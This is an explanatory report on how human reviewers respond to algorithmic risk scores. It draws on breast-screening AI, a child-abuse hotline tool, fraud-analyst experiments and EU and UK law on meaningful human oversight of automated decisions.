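"With the exams that AI was more uncertain about, radiologists also made more mistakes," Verboom said in Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. Pairs of radiologists found 88.9% of the cancers in examinations that the AI was certain about, and 72.3% of all cancers according to AJMC, a health-care journal. Cancer was about equally common whether the AI was certain or uncertain, so the radiologists must have found only about 61% of the cancers in the uncertain examinations. They had never seen the AI's output, so neither anchoring nor automation bias can explain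 the difference. The images were harder to read, or the women had denser breasts, which makes tumours harder to see.

The AI's scores for the uncertain images were still useful. Given one woman with cancer and one without, it ranked the one with cancer as more suspicious 87% of the time, compared with 96% for images where it was certain. But at the same rate of false alarms, it found fewer cancers in the uncertain images than the radiologists did. If radiologists followed its right and wrong verdicts equally often, as people did with the wildlife photographs, seeing its verdicts on these images would make them less accurate.

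Verboom's simulation assumes that radiologists read an escalated case as they would any other, which is a common weakness of such simulations. A change in the mix of cases, another common source of error, is probably small here because cancer was nearly as frequent in the uncertain examinations (8.6 per 1,000) as in the certain ones (9.8). But radiologists would know that the AI had been unsure, and knowing this helped people judging wildlife photographs but made hospital clinicians miss more treatments. Verboom wants a trial in a working programme. Such a trial could also randomise whether radiologists see the AI's score on the uncertain images, which neither the German nor the Swedish study did.

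## Staff who see the score at work: a child-abuse hotline and payment-fraud checks

In many of the experiments so far, the reviewer and the model were given the same photograph or X-ray. Staff at work often have information that the model lacks. A social worker who has just spoken to a worried teacher knows things that are not in any database, and may be harder to anchor to a score.

### How the hotline uses its score

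Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call screener takes each report, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the screener has also seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool's first version predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, and whether someone would report the child again.

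Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that staff see the highest score of any child in the report and must generate it before they finalise a decision. A typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes. The score appears only after the screener has heard the allegation and entered the details.

A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. Staff overruled many of these flags. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports a 61% agreement rate between December 2016 and November 2018.

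Hotline staff decide every report except those the law requires them to investigate, so there is no borderline band. The hotline is therefore evidence of how trained staff treat a visible score, but not of how they handle the cases that are hardest for a model. The procedure resembles judge-first review, except that screeners don't record a verdict before the score appears.

### When the screen showed wrong scores

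For more than two years, a fault made some scores wrong. The tool's database queries sometimes returned zero when a family's record contained something relevant, such as earlier contact with child services. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, and the errors made scores too low more often than too high. Screeners did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019 (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*).

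*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw up to the end of 2017 with the scores they should have seen.

| What the screen showed | Share of reports investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory flag, all reports | 66% |
| Mandatory flag, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, but the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, either correct or too high | About 30% |

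Screeners would have investigated the last two groups equally often if they had simply followed the displayed score. They also investigated about the same share of reports that deserved a flag, regardless of what the screen showed, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

The investigators' findings suggest that the screeners had good reason to depart from the score. Investigators accepted for services more than half of the families they visited after a score of 11 to 15 that had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited after a score in that range. Investigators never saw the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

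De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners could still open the records that the tool had misread, and could use information from the call itself. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. They could avoid the effects of an error without noticing it. For example, a screener who had already found several earlier reports in a family's file could recommend an investigation without suspecting that the displayed score of 12 should have been 18.

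This defence works against only some errors. The fault corrupted the tool's copy of the data but not the county's original records. If those records had been wrong, the screener and the tool could have made the same mistake.

### The pull that remained

Some wrong scores probably influenced decisions. Staff investigated 57% of the reports that the tool flagged by mistake. Before the tool existed, they had investigated 58% of the reports that would have deserved a flag, and about 45% of all reports. Mistaken flags may therefore have led staff to investigate less serious reports about as often as they had once investigated the most serious ones. However, many of the mistakenly flagged reports could have had correct scores of 16 or 17, just short of a flag. The need for a supervisor's approval may also have influenced screeners more than the score itself did.

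Cheng and Chouldechova compared reports with similar allegations and family details. At the same displayed score, staff were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate if the score was too low than if it was correct. They were only 4 points less likely to investigate if it was too high, and this difference disappeared among reports without a mandatory flag. The researchers call overestimates "sticky" and suggest that staff worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit. Overestimates may also be harder to spot, because a screener can see that a thick file contradicts a low score, but a thin file with a high score could mean that the tool has detected something the screener missed.

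In the same study, the chance of an investigation rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each extra point on the displayed score, so two similar reports that scored 10 and 15 would differ by about 4 percentage points. Anchoring can't explain all of this difference, because the score uses jail and mental-health records that screeners could look up but the researchers left out of their comparison.

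The link between score and decision was about three times as strong after the repair as during the fault (1.9 points for each point of score, compared with 0.6). Staff who followed the score blindly would have responded as strongly to wrong scores as to right ones. But the county had also introduced a new version of the tool shortly before the repair, which could explain some of the change.

None of these comparisons measures how often the staff's decisions were right. The corrected score is only a prediction, and the county seldom learns what happened in families it didn't visit.

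De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who had never worked without the score would resist its errors as well. Cheng and Chouldechova could check because 16 of the regular screeners had started after the tool was introduced and 11 had long experience from before it. The newer screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely (1.1 points for each point of score, compared with 0.8). But when the score was too low, both groups raised their rate of investigation by about the same amount (15 and 14 points). The newer screeners had worked alongside people who remembered the job without a score, so the result might not hold once those colleagues have left.

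### Who sees the score

The county hides the score from everyone who handles the case after the hotline. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) states that no investigator or caseworker sees the score, so that it can't affect their assessment of maltreatment or a decision to remove a child. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported the same rule soon after the launch and explained that the county did not want to bias investigators. Families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores either, according to an Associated Press investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website.

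Hiding the score from investigators also protects the county's checks on the model. If investigators saw a score of 20 and treated the family more severely, the score could help bring about the removal it predicted.

By 2024, screeners no longer saw a number for every report. If the score was 18 to 20 and the household included a child under 16, the screen showed "high-risk protocol" and preselected an investigation. If the score was 12 or lower and every child was at least 7, it showed "low-risk protocol" and preselected no investigation. Supervisors regularly overrode both. Screeners still saw a number for the remaining reports. In German breast screening, by contrast, radiologists saw no verdict on uncertain cases.

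The Allegheny County Department of Human Services report summarises interviews in which some screeners said they felt pressured to follow the tool, or reluctant to do the work needed to disagree with it. The interviews may not describe the screens now in use.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Larimer County, Colorado, tested a similar tool by deciding at random which families' scores its staff could see. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025; revised February 2026) followed 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to choose which reports to investigate. Someone first read the allegation aloud. The team could then look up each child's score for about half of the families, while the same software showed nothing for the others. The model scored both groups and the teams followed the same procedure, so the trial isolates the effect of being able to see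 the score, which neither of the breast-screening studies could do.

The model's inputs did not include the allegation. They were mainly records of the family's past contact with child protection, which staff could also look up. The score was a ranking and was easy to misread. A child who scored 15 had a 14% chance of removal within two years, compared with 48% for a child who scored 20. The screen showed these percentages in a corner, but teams seem to have discussed only the score.

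Grimon and Mills matched the children to statewide hospital records. Children whose scores were available to the teams later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. They also scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment.

The evidence for these benefits is encouraging but not strong. The fall in injuries narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), and the fall in the index narrowly met it (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. All six moved in the right direction, although later reports to child protection and removals did not detectably change. For some children in the visible group, a temporary failure stopped staff from seeing the score, and these children did no better than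 those in the hidden group, as one would expect if the score caused the improvement.

Teams that saw the scores seem to have chosen better among families at every score level, investigating more of the children who later suffered harm and fewer of those who stayed well. Seeing the scores did not make them investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. Their notes suggest that they talked more about who lived in the household and what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from searching for the family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation.

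Measures of reliance could miss this kind of benefit. A researcher who looked only at whether teams investigated more high-scoring children would have concluded that they ignored the score. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the score alone would have.

The gains came mostly from complicated reports, including those where the teams' notes expressed uncertainty. These are the closest equivalent to escalated cases, although here the staff, rather than the model, were unsure.

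A second randomised trial found a more direct effect of showing the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score to help decide which cases needed closer attention. Supervisors who saw it placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, with little change for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Some of that fall may have come simply from moving children out of homes where someone might have reported maltreatment again.

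Official interest in such tools seems to be growing. The US Administration for Children and Families published a brief in 2026 on the opportunities they offer, according to the think tank FREOPP. Allegheny County still uses its tool, according to its Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

The closest real counterpart to the hypothetical bank is a large online retailer that uses software from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Its model approves about 82% of payments and rejects about 3% automatically. Professional analysts review most of the rest.

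Jesus, Bento and colleagues (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021) asked three of these analysts to review payments from the uncertain band. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data and the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation listing the six features that most influenced the score. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and different payments. The ranges in the table cover three explanation methods.

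| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50% | 15% |
| Accuracy: data only | 62.0% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy: data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% |
| Accuracy: data, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 80.9–83.2% |
| Time: data only | 59.5 seconds | 79.2 seconds |
| Time: data and score | 44.6 seconds | 51.3 seconds |
| Time: data, score and explanation | 43.0–50.3 seconds | 57.7–67.3 seconds |

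The score made analysts faster in both experiments, but it appeared to lower their accuracy in the first and raise it in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included Jesus and several others from the first team, think the first design was misleading. Half of the payments in its artificial sample were fraudulent, compared with 15% of the payments analysts normally reviewed. The analysts were used to the lower rate, so they approved most payments and missed most of the fraud. They also couldn't pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they usually could, and the experiment counted every error equally, whatever the payment was worth.

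The first result was also statistically weak. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which met the 10% significance threshold Jesus and colleagues used but not the more common 5% threshold.

Accuracy is a poor measure in the second experiment too. Someone who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were under any display, but would have caught no fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated the revenue lost through wrong decisions. They assumed that a missed fraud costs three times the payment's value and a wrongly blocked payment 0.8 times. By this measure, analysts lost 9.5% of the possible revenue without the score and 8.9% with it, a difference that was not significant. With the score, they blocked 12% of legitimate payments instead of 19%, but still caught only about half of the fraud.

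About 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment came from analysts consulting senior colleagues less often. The share of payments they passed on fell from 5.9% to 2.2% when the score was visible, and the researchers added ten minutes for each payment passed on. The analysts' own work was only about 6 seconds faster per payment.

Explanations did not clearly improve accuracy or revenue, and two of the three kinds significantly slowed the analysts down. Analysts felt more confident with real explanations than with lists of randomly chosen features, but their decisions were about as good with either. Neither experiment tested showing evidence without a score.

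Both experiments showed the displays in the same order, so practice could have produced some of the improvement that seems to come from the score. Only three analysts took part, although they were the retailer's whole specialist team. The second experiment is more realistic than the first, but even its results are weak evidence of how other analysts would respond.

Payments in the retailer's review band scored between 500 and 617 out of 1,000, but only about 15% of the reviewed payments were fraudulent. An analyst at a bank that copied the system would greatly overestimate the risk by reading a score of 550 as a 55% chance of fraud.

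### Outside information, training and accountability

The hotline screeners could use information from the call that the tool lacked, but the fraud analysts had less of an advantage over their model. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model used the same signals in the transaction data as the analysts did, which would explain why its score saved time but hardly any money. If so, analysts would also have trouble catching the model's mistakes, much like the hospital clinicians who were misled by inaccurate predictions. The experiments don't show whether they did, because the results for payments with misleading scores weren't reported separately.

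At the retailer, mainly the senior analysts gathered outside information, for example by contacting the customer. Showing the score more than halved the number of payments that reached them. If that happened at a bank, showing the score could weaken the protection that helped the hotline's staff. The bank could guard against this by requiring a call to the customer for some payments, regardless of the score or the reviewer's confidence.

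Training may help staff see where their own information matters. Before the Colorado trial, staff worked through examples in which the score should not decide whether to investigate. A child with no history might score low, but the law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. A report that doesn't describe abuse or neglect gives no legal ground for an investigation, even if the child has a long history and a high score. Allegheny's staff had a three-hour session before the launch, yet in later interviews screeners did not know which data the tool used. Some had rerun it with slightly altered details to find out. No study compared trained with untrained staff, so the effect of either programme is unknown.

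Accountability can make screeners defer to the score less or more. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias. But a screener who closes a high-scoring report may fear blame if the child is later hurt, and is unlikely to be blamed for an investigation that finds nothing. Requiring a supervisor's signature adds to that imbalance, though it also brings in a second person who can catch a wrong score.

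Allegheny County planned in 2024 to give screeners individual feedback on which kinds of override improved or worsened their decisions. The fraud analysts said they normally received such feedback at work and missed it in the experiment. Feedback will be harder to provide at the hotline. An investigator visits after a screener overrules a low score, so the county finds out more about the family, but often nobody visits after a screener overrules a high score, and the county may learn that the decision was wrong only if someone calls again.

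## What European and British law asks of a human reviewer

An organisation may send uncertain cases to a person for legal reasons as well as for accuracy. Data protection law in the EU and Britain restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone, and the EU's AI Act will regulate how people oversee certain AI systems. None of these laws specifies whether a reviewer should see the model's score, but they affect the choice because an organisation may have to show that its reviewers used their own judgment and understood the model's output.

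### Decisions a computer makes alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data. *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

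At the hypothetical bank, Article 22 matters most for the payments that the model blocks without review. Blocking a single purchase may be too minor for the article to apply. An automatic freeze on someone's account over suspected fraud can be significant enough, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. However, the GDPR's introductory text mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which EU or national law can authorise automated decisions.

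For escalated payments, the bank needs to know how much a reviewer must do before the decision no longer counts as "solely" automated. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, which predates recent changes to British law, summarises the tests used by the ICO and the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU regulators. Reviewers must take an active part and have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They must weigh the recommendation and consider all the input data as well as other factors. If they routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated.

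A bank that hides its scores could still struggle to meet the requirement to consider other factors. The ICO argues that a review may not be meaningful if the reviewer has only the data the model used. If reviewers work mainly from transaction data, as the online retailer's analysts did, calling some customers would help more than changing the display.

### When a score counts as the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided whether to lend.

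In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. On those facts, the score played a "determining role" and significantly affected the applicant.

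The judges wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain how it calculated the score. The lender might have to explain the score but usually wouldn't have the information to do so. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate scores and another act on them.

Credit scoring of this kind remains lawful after the judgment if one of the Article 22 exceptions applies and the safeguards are in place. The CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains that the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

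Having an employee review each application may therefore make little legal difference for a lender that buys scores. If the employee nearly always refuses the loan after seeing a low score, the agency's score can count as an automated decision. Under the regulators' test, the lender's own refusal could also count as solely automated, because the employee merely approved it.

The judgment is less directly relevant to a bank that calculates its own scores. Because the bank produces the score and makes the final decision, it can explain both, so the gap that concerned the judges is smaller. The bank could still fail the regulators' test.

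The CJEU set no percentage for "almost all cases", and a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are copying the model. If a lender's model and its staff are each right 97.5% of the time and make independent errors, they will agree on about 95% of applications even when the staff never see the model's output. On the bank's escalated payments, reviewers who can't see the score agree with the model only 54% of the time. By the earlier formula, 95% agreement with the score shown would mean that they copied the model about 89% of the time. A bank that hides the score on a random sample of payments can compare agreement with and without the score and use the result as evidence.

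Measuring agreement separately for unfavourable recommendations would also be wise, because the finding in the SCHUFA case concerned refusals. If a model recommends "fraud" and "legitimate" equally often, an overall agreement rate of 80% could mean that reviewers follow 99% of the "fraud" recommendations and 61% of the "legitimate" ones.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's detailed rules on oversight cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. The rules would therefore apply to a model that assesses the bank's loan applicants but not to the one that scores its card payments for fraud.

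The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the main rule. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, and to disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

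The awareness requirement in Article 14 is modest. A provider could plausibly meet it with a warning and some training, although neither reliably prevents automation bias. The article does not require a provider to prove that reviewers resist bad advice, or to choose the display that produces the fewest errors.

The duty to support correct interpretation has clearer consequences for a designer who shows a score. If a lender's scores are not probabilities, like those of the online retailer and the Swedish screening trial, the lender would have to help staff understand them, for example by stating how many applicants with the same score failed to repay.

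Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks out a face in a crowd, until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

The text doesn't define "separately", and the value of a second person depends on how that word is applied in practice. If two people each wrongly confirm 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1%. If the second always agrees with the first, both will confirm 10%. Hiding the first person's verdict from the second would help, but both could still be swayed by a "97% match" on the screen.

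Neither person can work completely blind, because they have to know which match they are checking, but they could compare the two photographs without seeing the match score. A stricter design would show the camera image beside several similar faces without revealing which one the system had picked, as in a police line-up. The text allows both designs but doesn't require either of them.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The original date for most of the high-risk rules was 2 August 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with two later dates:

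| Type of high-risk system | Date Article 14 starts to apply |
|---|---|
| Systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including credit scoring and remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender that makes no significant design changes to an older system may therefore never have to meet Article 14.

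### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026).

In Britain, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using automated analysis to evaluate a person. Credit scoring is a typical example.

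Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. British organisations can usually make significant automated decisions without needing an exception. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, or that rely on a short list of pre-approved public-interest purposes. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

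The ICO's March 2026 guidance on the new test is a draft, which was open for comments until 29 May (ICO, 2026). The final version will feed into a statutory code of practice (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The law firm Burges Salmon expected the code by the end of the year (*Automated decision-making*, 2026).

Under the ICO draft, reviewers should be able to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind the decision. The review must happen before the decision takes effect and cover every person concerned, so spot checks are not enough. If the bank used some automatically blocked payments as decoys, the blocked payments that nobody reviewed would still be solely automated decisions.

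The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, applies the test to people who can see a score. Most employers in its inquiry believed their software only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested they were using it to make solely automated ones. In one case study, a manager sees candidates' answers along with a red, amber or green rating. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager carries them out.

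Managers in this position might read the answers more carefully if they saw the colours only afterwards. But reading every application would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save. The ICO also accepts the alternative of openly treating the rejections as automated and giving candidates the legal safeguards.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, accepts that human involvement can be meaningful when the reviewer sees the model's score. In one example it calls meaningful, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, considers other material such as CVs, and then decides.

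EPIC, an American privacy group, told the ICO that the scope of its guidance was too narrow and warned of a "massive loophole" if a person could press a button while the system made all the real decisions. The recruitment report partly closes that loophole, because it covers how managers behave and not just whether one is present. Enforcing the distinction is harder, since a regulator can't easily tell a considered rejection from a careless one unless the employer keeps good records.

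### The legal case for each display

The laws give some support to hiding the score at first. Reviewers who record a verdict before they see the model's output can hardly be rubber-stamping it, and the record helps prove that they made their own assessment. Concern about automation bias also supports this approach, as does the power not to use a system in a particular situation.

Other parts of the texts imply that someone sees the output, because nobody can interpret or override a recommendation without knowing what it is. The older ICO guidance also suggests that a confidence score could help reviewers, because a low score indicates that they need to contribute more to the decision. When people are entitled to an explanation of an automated decision, someone at the organisation needs to be able to find out how the system reached it.

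Article 14 does not necessarily rule out blind review, because it concerns the people assigned to oversee a system, who need not be the people deciding each case. A lender could have loan officers decide cases without seeing the scores while a supervisor monitors the scores and can switch the model off. A blind reviewer also has no automated verdict to approve without scrutiny. No court has tested this reading of Article 14, which isn't in force for any system.

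| Display | Legal argument in its favour | Possible legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Blind review | The reviewer's judgment can't rest on the score | Someone else must be able to interpret and override the output |
| Deferral notice | It reveals a limit of the model without giving a verdict | Reviewers may misread it as a verdict |
| Evidence without a verdict | It puts relevant data in front of the reviewer | One-sided evidence may work like a hidden recommendation |
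| Judge-first review | It records an independent verdict and still allows the reviewer to interpret the output | A hasty first verdict proves little |
| Visible review | The reviewer can question or override the output at once | The organisation may struggle to show that agreement was more than routine |

Judge-first review has the strongest case because it fits both sets of requirements without relying on a second person to oversee the model, but it is not compulsory. Under the legislation, designers can decide whether to show a number, a category or a recommendation, and when to show it. The ICO offers only general advice on this, such as testing possible screens with reviewers early on.

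The designer has less freedom to hide the model's output when a customer contests an automatic decision. If the model blocks a payment and the customer complains, the employee handling the complaint already knows the outcome. The bank can still hide the exact score until that employee has considered the customer's explanation and the rest of the evidence.
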